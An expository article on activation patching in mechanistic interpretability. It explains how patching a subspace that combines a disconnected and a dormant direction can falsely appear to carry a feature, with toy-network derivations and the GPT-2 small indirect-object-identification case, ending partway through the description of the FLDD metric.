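# How unused subspaces of a neural network can produce correct counterfactual outputs

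## Representations, subspaces and activation patching

A neural network computes its output in stages, and at each stage it produces an activation, a vector of numbers that depends on the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these vectors, and the weights that connect them, to work out how a network arrives at its answers. In activation patching, one of the field's main experimental tools, they run the network on one input, overwrite part of an activation with the value it takes on another input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If it does, they usually conclude that the part they overwrote encodes whatever differs between the two inputs. This conclusion is less reliable when that part is a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional set of directions inside the activation), because patching a subspace can produce the predicted change even if the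 network does not normally use that subspace.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The Colosseum prompt is the base input, whose run the researcher alters, and the Eiffel Tower prompt is the source input, which supplies the replacement activation. The counterfactual output is "Paris", the answer the network should give if the landmark were the Eiffel Tower and everything else stayed as in the base prompt.

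### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a signal can travel from layer 7 to layer 9 without involving layer 8. At the end, a final linear map turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

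Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. In the running example, some head has to carry information about the landmark to the final position, where the network predicts the city. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by an input matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. This gives a hidden vector of activations, one per neuron. A second matrix, the down-projection $W_{out}$, maps the hidden vector back to the size of the stream. The hidden vector is typically four times as long as the stream, and it affects the rest of the network only through $W_{out}$.

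### Null space and row space

A matrix that maps a long vector to a shorter one has to discard something. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns three numbers into two. It maps the vector $(1, 1, -1)$ to $(0, 0)$, and it does the same to every multiple of that vector. This line is the null space of $W$. The row space consists of the directions orthogonal to it, and here it is the plane that the two rows of $W$ span.

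Any activation is the sum of a vector in the null space of $W$ and a vector in its row space. For example, $h = (3, 1, 1)$ is the sum of $(1, 1, -1)$, from the null space, and $(2, 0, 2)$, from the row space. $W$ maps both $h$ and $(2, 0, 2)$ to $(4, 2)$. Adding five more copies of $(1, 1, -1)$ to $h$ gives $(8, 6, -4)$, which $W$ still maps to $(4, 2)$.

In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. A random direction in the hidden activations therefore has, on average, at least three quarters of its squared length in the null space, and that component has no effect on the rest of the network.

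### Patching a whole component

The original form of the technique replaces the entire activation of a component:

1. Run the network on the source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run the network on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", and replace the component's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of the unaltered base run.

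The patched component may be the output of one attention head, the hidden activations of an MLP layer, or the whole residual stream at one position. If patching it makes "Paris" more likely than "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark that later layers respond to.

What activation patching can trace depends on the choice of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) contrasts patching with ablation, which sets an activation to zero and so removes all the information in it, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact, and that it concerns the Colosseum. A well-chosen pair of prompts varies one property and holds the others fixed. Swapping in an activation from an Italian version of the sentence would trace the language, and swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would trace which attribute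 the network looks up. A patching result therefore holds for the kind of prompts that produced it and not automatically for others.

A patch that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. If the output changes only when two components both change, patching either one alone has no effect. Some networks also contain backup heads, which take over part of a task when another head is disrupted and so make that head look less important than it is.

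### Measuring the effect

Two measures are common in this literature. The logit difference is the score (logit) for one answer minus the score for another, here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). It equals the log odds between the two answers, because the network's probability for a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Interchange accuracy is the fraction of patches after which the network gives the counterfactual output.

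Logit difference and interchange accuracy can disagree sharply. Suppose the Colosseum run has a logit difference of −4, and a patch raises it to −1. The odds against "Paris" have fallen from about 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, yet the patch still counts as a failure under interchange accuracy. Makelov and colleagues prefer logit difference because several components usually contribute to one answer, and a component that moves the odds halfway matters even if it never flips a prediction alone. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that contributions to the residual stream add up in logits but not in probabilities, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. The choice of metric affected the results in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), where patching MLP layers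 in the larger GPT-2 XL made the last token of the subject look more important by probability than by logit difference.

Logit difference also has a weakness, which is that it can rise even when a patch transfers no information about Paris. A patch that only damages the base run will usually lower the logit for "Rome", and this increases the difference. We can detect this by looking at the two logits separately.

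### From components to directions

A successful patch of a whole component doesn't show which part of the activation vector mattered, because a vector of 768 or 3,072 numbers carries many properties of the text at once. To isolate smaller parts, researchers mostly look for directions in activation space rather than single neurons. This choice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent features (properties of the input, such as the tense of a verb or the city of a landmark) as directions. How far an activation extends along a direction gives the value of that feature.

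Such directions need not line up with neurons. The residual stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions, in which case there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes this idea as the superposition hypothesis.

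It is still unclear how much of the linear representation hypothesis is true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) doubts that the usual formulation is falsifiable, and argues that such a claim is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Subspace patching needs only the weak form, and only for the feature and location under study. In some cases, there is decent evidence that this holds. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into low-dimensional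 subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out. One such subspace, in GPT-2, is three-dimensional.

### Patching a subspace

Subspace patching replaces only the projection of an activation onto a chosen subspace. For a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, write $\text{act}_A$ for the component's activation on the source input (Eiffel Tower) and $\text{act}_B$ for its activation on the base input (Colosseum). The patched activation is

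$$\text{act}_B + (v \cdot \text{act}_A - v \cdot \text{act}_B)\, v.$$

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along $v$. The patch moves the base activation along $v$ by the difference between the two dot products and leaves its components orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. If the two activations have the same projection on $v$, the patch has no effect.

For a subspace of several dimensions, let the columns of a matrix $V$ be an orthonormal basis of it. Then $VV^\top$ is the projection onto the subspace, and the patched activation is

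$$\text{act}_B + VV^\top(\text{act}_A - \text{act}_B).$$

When the subspace is the whole space, $VV^\top$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to whole-component patching.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it returns "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) has hidden activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has hidden activation (0.60, 1.28). Giving the variable $x_1$ its source value should produce "true", since $x_2$ is already 1. But if we overwrite only the neuron $h_1$, the activation becomes (0.60, 0.94), the sum is 1.54,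 and the network returns "false". We can instead patch along $v = (0.94, 0.34)$, the direction that encodes $x_1$, which is 20 degrees from the $h_1$ axis. The source projection is 1 and the base projection is 0, so the patch adds $v$ to the base activation and gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is then 1.88, and the network returns "true".

### Distributed alignment search

The angle is known in advance in that example but not in a language model, so Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it by gradient descent. DAS learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, in effect a rotation of the activation space. It rotates the base and source activations, replaces the first few coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotates the result back. Those coordinates define the subspace.

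Training requires a hypothesis in the form of a small explicit program with named variables. For the landmarks it could be "look up the city of the landmark, then output the city". Setting the program's variable to its source value yields a counterfactual label for each pair of prompts: "Paris" for the Colosseum prompt with the Eiffel Tower as source. DAS then adjusts $R$ to make the patched network produce these labels. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, lightly adapted, the loss over $N$ pairs is

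$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_R(c_i \mid x_i, \hat{h}_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the base input, $\hat{h}_i$ the patched activation and $c_i$ the counterfactual label. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout; only $R$ changes. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

The original DAS method requires a manual search over the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number with a trainable mask. Makelov and colleagues trained single directions on several hundred pairs, using logit difference as the objective.

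DAS finds subspaces that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with an interchange accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search. But perfect accuracy did not always establish what a subspace represented. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another. DAS found a subspace for "this word entails that word" with perfect interchange accuracy, but a second rotation split it almost completely into the identities of the two words.

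They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. DAS achieved nothing in small networks, but interchange accuracy began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the result for the wide ones looks more like a warning about how much a search can find when it has enough directions to choose from.

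### The inference from patch to representation

Suppose that DAS returns a direction $v$ in the hidden activations of some MLP layer, and that on new pairs of landmarks, patching $v$ makes the network answer with the source landmark's city. Researchers usually infer that the network uses $v$ to represent the city, but this draws a conclusion about unaltered runs from evidence about altered ones. Because the weights are frozen, the patch's success shows that a route from $v$ to the output exists, but not that the network uses that route on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues identify the assumption this inference needs, which is that interventions create states that are realistic for the network, and they note that researchers often leave it untested.

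## How a disconnected and a dormant direction together change the output

Suppose again that patching a direction $v$ in the hidden activations of an MLP layer makes the network answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt. Write $\Delta = \text{act}_A - \text{act}_B$ for the difference between the source and base activations. The patch adds $(v \cdot \Delta)\,v$ to the base activation and so changes the layer's output by

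$$(v \cdot \Delta)\; W_{out}v.$$

$v \cdot \Delta$ is the difference between the two prompts' activations along $v$, and $W_{out}v$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream for each unit of movement along $v$. If either is zero, the patch does nothing. According to Makelov and colleagues, a patch can therefore succeed only if the two prompts activate $v$ differently and moving the activation along $v$ can change the network's output.

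When the network really uses a direction to represent the city, activations along it differ between the prompts and influence the output. The formula also allows these two properties to come from different directions. Suppose the activations for the two landmarks differ along a direction in the null space of $W_{out}$, where the difference cannot affect the output. Suppose also that a second direction would push the answer towards "Paris" if activated, but both prompts activate it equally. Patching either direction alone changes nothing. Patching their sum can change the answer, because the prompts differ along the sum, which also influences the output. Makelov and colleagues call the null-space direction disconnected, the second direction dormant, and their sum illusory. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object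 to the word "illusion" but do not dispute the algebra.

### Disconnected and dormant subspaces

The formal definitions cover subspaces of any dimension. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output probabilities over the possible answers on input $x$, and let $U$ be a subspace of some component's activation space. Let $u_y$ be the projection onto $U$ of the component's activation on an input $y$, and let $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x)$ be the output on $x$ when the activation's projection onto $U$ is set to $u$.

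- $U$ is **disconnected** if $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x) = M(x)$ for every $u$ in $U$.
- $U$ is **dormant** if $M_{U \leftarrow u_y}(x) \approx M(x)$ with high probability over inputs $x$ and $y$ from the data distribution, but some other value $u$ makes $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x)$ substantially different from $M(x)$.

The null space of $W_{out}$ is a disconnected subspace of an MLP layer's hidden activations on any text, because disconnection depends only on the weights. Whether a subspace is dormant also depends on the distribution of inputs. If every prompt is an English sentence about a landmark, a direction that distinguishes English from Italian has nearly the same value on all of them, so patching it from one prompt to another changes almost nothing. The direction is dormant on these prompts, even though the network may use it constantly on other text.

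The definition of a dormant subspace also doesn't specify which way activating it moves the output. For the mechanism in this section, the output has to move towards the counterfactual output, so activating the dormant direction must make "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome".

Grant and colleagues use "dormant" differently. Their "dormant behavioral changes" are changes to an activation that have no effect in one set of contexts but alter the network's behaviour in another. The definition above is based on the value to which the subspace is set rather than on the context.

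### Deriving the patched output

Let $v_{\text{disc}}$ and $v_{\text{dorm}}$ be orthogonal vectors of length 1, the first disconnected and the second dormant. In an MLP layer this means that $W_{out}v_{\text{disc}} = 0$. For simplicity, assume that the dormant direction has exactly the same projection on both prompts, so that $v_{\text{dorm}} \cdot \Delta = 0$. Their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the direction to patch is

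$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}).$$

The difference between the two prompts along $v$ comes entirely from the disconnected direction:

$$v \cdot \Delta = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta + v_{\text{dorm}} \cdot \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta.$$

The patched activation is therefore

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta)\, v.$$

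The influence of $v$ on the layer's output comes entirely from the dormant direction:

$$W_{out}v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(W_{out}v_{\text{disc}} + W_{out}v_{\text{dorm}}) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, W_{out}v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

Multiplying the patched activation by $W_{out}$ then gives

$$W_{out}\,\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = W_{out}\,\text{act}_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta)\; W_{out}v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

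The patch uses $v$ twice, once to measure the difference between the prompts and once to move the activation. Each time, only one of the two parts of $v$ contributes, with weight $1/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the two weights gives the factor of one half.

The new term is the effect of moving along $v_{\text{dorm}}$ by an amount that depends on the difference along $v_{\text{disc}}$. In the landmark example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ along a direction that $W_{out}$ discards, and the patch uses this difference to move the activation along a direction that $W_{out}$ passes on. The layer's output to the residual stream then favours "Paris", which it does on neither prompt without the patch.

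A real direction will rarely split this cleanly, but in an MLP layer there is always a unique split $v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}$ into its projections on the null space and row space of $W_{out}$. Wu and colleagues expand the effect of a patch in these terms. Of the four products, the two that contain $W_{out}v_{\text{null}}$ are zero, which leaves

$$(v \cdot \Delta)\,W_{out}v = (v_{\text{null}} \cdot \Delta)\,W_{out}v_{\text{row}} + (v_{\text{row}} \cdot \Delta)\,W_{out}v_{\text{row}}.$$

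The term with $v_{\text{null}} \cdot \Delta$ comes from differences that the later layers never receive in an unaltered run. If $v_{\text{row}}$ is perfectly dormant, this term is the whole effect. If the two prompts also differ along $v_{\text{row}}$, that difference contributes to the effect.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear network small enough to calculate by hand. It takes one number $x$, computes three hidden units $h = x\,w_1$ and returns $y = w_2 \cdot h$, with

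$$w_1 = (1, 0, 1), \qquad w_2 = (0, 2, 1).$$

On input $x$ the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$, so the network copies its input. The unit $h_1$ holds $x$, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The unit $h_2$ has an output weight of 2 but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. The unit $h_3$ receives the input and passes it to the output.

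The base input is $x = 1$ and the source input is $x' = 3$. Their hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$, and a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 3. The table shows the results of patching various subspaces.

| Subspace patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
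| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| all three units | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching $h_1$ gives it the source value, which the output weight of 0 then discards. Patching $h_2$ replaces 0 by 0. But consider the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two. The base state has projection $1/\sqrt{2}$ on it and the source state has projection $3/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

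$$\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0).$$

The state becomes $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$, the same as if we had patched $h_3$.

The patch moves $h_1$ only halfway to its source value and moves $h_2$ by the same amount, to 1. No input to this network can produce $h_2 = 1$, because the weight for that unit in $w_1$ is 0. $h_3$ keeps its base value and still contributes 1 to the output, while $h_2$ adds a correction of 2. If we patch $h_3$ as well, the state is $(2, 1, 3)$ and the output overshoots to 5.

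None of this depends on the choice of 1 and 3. For any base $x$ and source $x'$, patching along $v$ gives the state

$$\left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. So the direction $v$ has perfect interchange accuracy on every possible pair of inputs, and so does $h_3$. Testing on more pairs, or on held-out ones, cannot tell them apart.

The exact match depends on the output weight of $h_2$. The patch moves $h_2$ by half the difference between the inputs, and a weight of 2 doubles this change to the full difference. With a weight of 1 the output would be 2, and with a weight of 4 it would be 5. The sign of the weight matters less, because we can choose a direction to match it. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues give $h_2$ a weight of −2, and the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then produces the correct output.

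### Two effects that cancel

We can also describe the same numbers as two signals that $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry together and that cancel. The directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ are orthogonal and span the same plane as $h_1$ and $h_2$. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +2. Patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(1, -1, 0)$ to the state and changes the output by −2, from 1 to −1. If we patch the whole plane, the two changes to $h_2$ cancel, the state is $(3, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1.

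Wu and colleagues write this out by using the two diagonal directions and $h_3$ as axes. On input $x$, the coordinate along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$, and the output responds to it with weight $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a contribution of $x$. The other diagonal contributes $-x$, and $h_3$ contributes $x$. In these terms the network computes

$$x - x + x = x.$$

The network copies its input by two routes and subtracts one copy. A patch along a single diagonal changes only one of the two terms that normally cancel.

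To relate this to a transformer, we can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one component, such as an MLP layer, and $h_3$ as the part of the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching the whole component then has no effect, while patching one direction inside it has the full effect. A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of the parts can have opposite signs. In a linear network, the effects of patching orthogonal directions that together span a component add up exactly to the effect of patching the component. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the same holds to first order in nonlinear networks, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

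A subspace can also be dormant while a line inside it is not. The plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is dormant because patching it with any natural value leaves the output unchanged, while setting $h_2$ to a value it doesn't naturally take changes the output. The line along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies in this plane, and patching that line with natural values changes the output every time. A search for directions inside a component can therefore find one that affects the output even if patching the whole component has no effect.

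I don't think the arithmetic supports either description over the other. "The layer contributes nothing" and "the layer contributes two things that cancel" make the same predictions for this network, including for every patch in the table. The difference matters only if we have an independent reason to regard certain directions as the network's real variables.

### Why equal weights work best

So far $v$ has contained the disconnected and dormant directions in equal parts. Makelov and colleagues prove that this is the strongest combination when every source and base prompt has the same projection on $v_{\text{dorm}}$.

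Any direction of length 1 in the plane of the two vectors has the form

$$v = \cos\alpha\; v_{\text{disc}} + \sin\alpha\; v_{\text{dorm}}$$

for some angle $\alpha$. Patching along $v$ moves the activation by $(v \cdot \Delta)\,v$, and the part of this movement that lies along $v_{\text{dorm}}$ is $(v \cdot \Delta)\sin\alpha$. Since the dormant projection is constant, $v_{\text{dorm}} \cdot \Delta = 0$, and so $v \cdot \Delta = \cos\alpha\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta)$. The movement along the dormant direction is therefore

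$$\cos\alpha \sin\alpha\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\alpha\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta).$$

The angle is the same for every pair of prompts, so averaging over pairs only replaces $\Delta$ with its mean. Between 0° and 90°, $\sin 2\alpha$ is largest at $\alpha = 45°$, where $\cos\alpha = \sin\alpha = 1/\sqrt{2}$. This completes the proof and shows that no combination can achieve a factor greater than one half.

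The formula reflects a trade-off. Turning the direction from $v_{\text{disc}}$ toward $v_{\text{dorm}}$ raises its influence on the output from low to high, but reduces the share of the difference between the prompts that it picks up from nearly all to almost none. In the three-unit network, with the same base and source as before, patching gives an output of 2 at an angle of 15 degrees, about 2.73 at 30 degrees and 3 at 45 degrees.

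The peak is fairly flat, so a direction with somewhat unequal weights can still be nearly optimal. For example, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found by training with DAS in GPT-2 small has null-space and row-space parts with lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, compared with the predicted 0.71 for each.

The lemma compares only directions within one plane, so it doesn't determine which disconnected direction to use. In the formula, the effect is proportional to $v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta$, so the best disconnected direction for a single pair of prompts points along the null-space part of $\Delta$. When the same direction is used for many pairs, the effect depends on how consistently the prompts differ along it.

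If the dormant projection varies a little between prompts, the optimum shifts away from 45 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the more general rule that, to first order, the direction with the largest effect bisects the angle between the change in the activation and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. When the activation changes only along $v_{\text{disc}}$ and the output responds only to $v_{\text{dorm}}$, that angle is 90 degrees, so the optimum is at 45 degrees.

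### Subspaces of more than one dimension

The same mechanism works in subspaces with many dimensions, which researchers often patch. As before, let the columns of $V$ be an orthonormal basis of the subspace, so the patch adds $VV^\top\Delta$ to the base activation. Suppose the subspace consists of the direction $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$ and further orthogonal directions along which the source and base activations are equal. $\Delta$ has no component along these extra directions, so the patch adds the same vector and gives the same output as patching $v$ alone. High-dimensional activation spaces are likely to contain many directions that barely vary with the feature under study, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that wherever there is a misleading direction, there are also misleading subspaces of higher dimension.

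Suppose we add a fourth hidden unit to the three-unit network, and this unit equals 5 on every input. Patching the plane spanned by $(1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and the fourth unit has the same effect as patching the original direction, because the fourth unit's value of 5 is replaced with 5.

The construction works only if the subspace contains the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions without containing each of them separately. Patching the whole plane spanned by the two directions has no effect, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together in the table. Adding a dimension to the subspace can therefore remove the effect entirely, if the new dimension's contribution cancels it. Makelov and colleagues describe the subspace as built from the direct sum of the two directions, but taken literally, that would be the whole plane.

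### The choice of basis

In the three-unit network it seems obvious that $h_3$ is the real carrier of the signal and that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is an impostor. But this depends on taking $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ as the units. Makelov and colleagues rewrite the hidden layer in another orthonormal basis:

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(-1, 1, -2), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(-1, 1, 1).$$

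The suspect direction is now the first axis. To see what each axis does, we need the hidden state and the output weights in the new coordinates.

| Axis | Value on input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | $x/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | carries the signal |
| $d_2$ | $-3x/\sqrt{6}$ | 0 | disconnected |
| $d_3$ | 0 | $\sqrt{3}$ | dormant |

The output is still $\sqrt{2} \cdot x/\sqrt{2} = x$, because rotating the hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes. After the rotation, the suspect direction carries the input to the output, as $h_3$ did before. One of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant.

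In the new basis, the old unit $h_3$ is the one that looks suspicious. It is approximately $-0.82\,d_2 + 0.58\,d_3$, a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Patching $h_3$ from 1 to 3 leaves the coordinate along $d_1$ at its base value, which contributes 1 to the output, and moves the coordinate along $d_3$ from 0 to about 1.15, which contributes another 2. Since the coordinate along $d_3$ is 0 on every natural input, we could describe this patch exactly as we described the other one. It leaves the ordinary signal in place and adds a correction through a silent unit.

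Patching $h_3$, the supposedly genuine patch, produces a slightly less natural hidden state than patching the suspect direction, if naturalness is measured by distance from the states that occur on real inputs. Those states all lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$, which Wu and colleagues call the data-induced submanifold. Both patches leave this line. Patching the suspect direction gives $(2, 1, 1)$, about 1.22 from the line, while patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 3)$, about 1.41 from it.

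Whether a direction is disconnected or dormant doesn't depend on the basis. Both $h_1$ and $d_2$ are disconnected because they are orthogonal to $w_2$, and both $h_2$ and $d_3$ are dormant because they are orthogonal to $w_1$ but not to $w_2$. But a three-dimensional space contains many directions of each kind, and each basis includes different ones, so the basis determines which direction is left and appears to carry the signal.

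Wu and colleagues think this network has several correct descriptions. Further interventions can sometimes distinguish such descriptions, for example by testing every hidden unit against a variable instead of only one, but they expect that more than one fully correct description will often remain in complex models. Makelov and colleagues agree that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, but argue that a transformer has boundaries that this network lacks. In a transformer, a signal in the residual stream that passes around the MLP layer plays the role of $h_3$, so a rotation like the one above would have to mix the layer's hidden activations with activations outside it. They consider such mixtures poor units of explanation because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work: heads dominate in tasks that manipulate text from the prompt, and MLP layers in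 recalling facts and common word pairs.

If we fix a boundary around $h_1$ and $h_2$ and treat them as one component, its state on input $x$ is $(x, 0)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2)$. The component therefore contributes 0 to the output on every input, and rotating the basis within it doesn't change that. We can still describe it as two signals that cancel, but we can no longer describe $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ as the sole carrier of $x$, because any rotated basis that contains this direction also contains the one that cancels it.

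## The mechanism in GPT-2 small's name-completion task

Makelov and colleagues built their three-unit network to contain a disconnected and a dormant direction. In 2023, they tested whether a trained language model also contains such a pair, using GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Other researchers had already worked out in unusual detail how this model performs one task, including which components carry the signal that a patch should change.

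### The task and its circuit

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The subject, John, is named twice, and the indirect object, Mary, is named once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and model, partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong (about 20% in that study).

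Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that performs the task together. It consists of 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. Four S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, carry this information to the last token of the prompt ("to") and write it into the residual stream there.
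3. Three Name Mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, read it from the stream. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The S-Inhibition heads write two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared in the sentence. The position signal has the larger effect. It takes only two values, because the repeated name comes either second in the opening clause ("Mary and John … John") or first ("John and Mary … John"). Makelov and colleagues call these patterns ABB and BAB. A single direction could plausibly encode the difference, which makes the position signal a good target for DAS.

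Patching the position signal should make the model give the wrong name. Let the ABB prompt above be the base input and its BAB counterpart be the source. In the source, the Name Movers should avoid the first name and attend to the second. If the patched signal makes them do the same in the base prompt, they attend to "John", so "John" is the counterfactual output.

The MLP in layer 8 comes after the last S-Inhibition heads and before the first Name Movers. The signal can bypass it through the residual stream, as $h_3$ bypassed the other two units in the three-unit network. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP layers closely. In initial tests, they found that GPT-2 small still performed the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. This is fairly weak evidence about layer 8, and patching that layer directly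 is a better test.

The circuit is also incomplete as a reference. It reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit does not fully carry over to GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, where some of the heads that directly affect the output don't attend to the two names.

### Two learned directions

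Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn two directions at the last token, $v_{\text{MLP}}$ in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and $v_{\text{resid}}$ in the residual stream just after layer 8. Both locations come after the S-Inhibition heads and before the Name Movers.

They trained each direction to raise the logit of whichever name the source prompt's position signal would select, relative to the other name. The base and source prompts contained the same two names in half of the training pairs and four different names in the other half, where a direction that carried over a name's identity rather than its position would not help.

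The dataset had 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, split equally between training and testing. Training used two sentence templates and testing used a third, so the test prompts shared only their grammatical pattern with the training prompts. On the test prompts, GPT-2 small predicted the correct name about 91% of the time, with an average logit difference of about 3.3. Each test patch used two prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause.

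The main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}.$$

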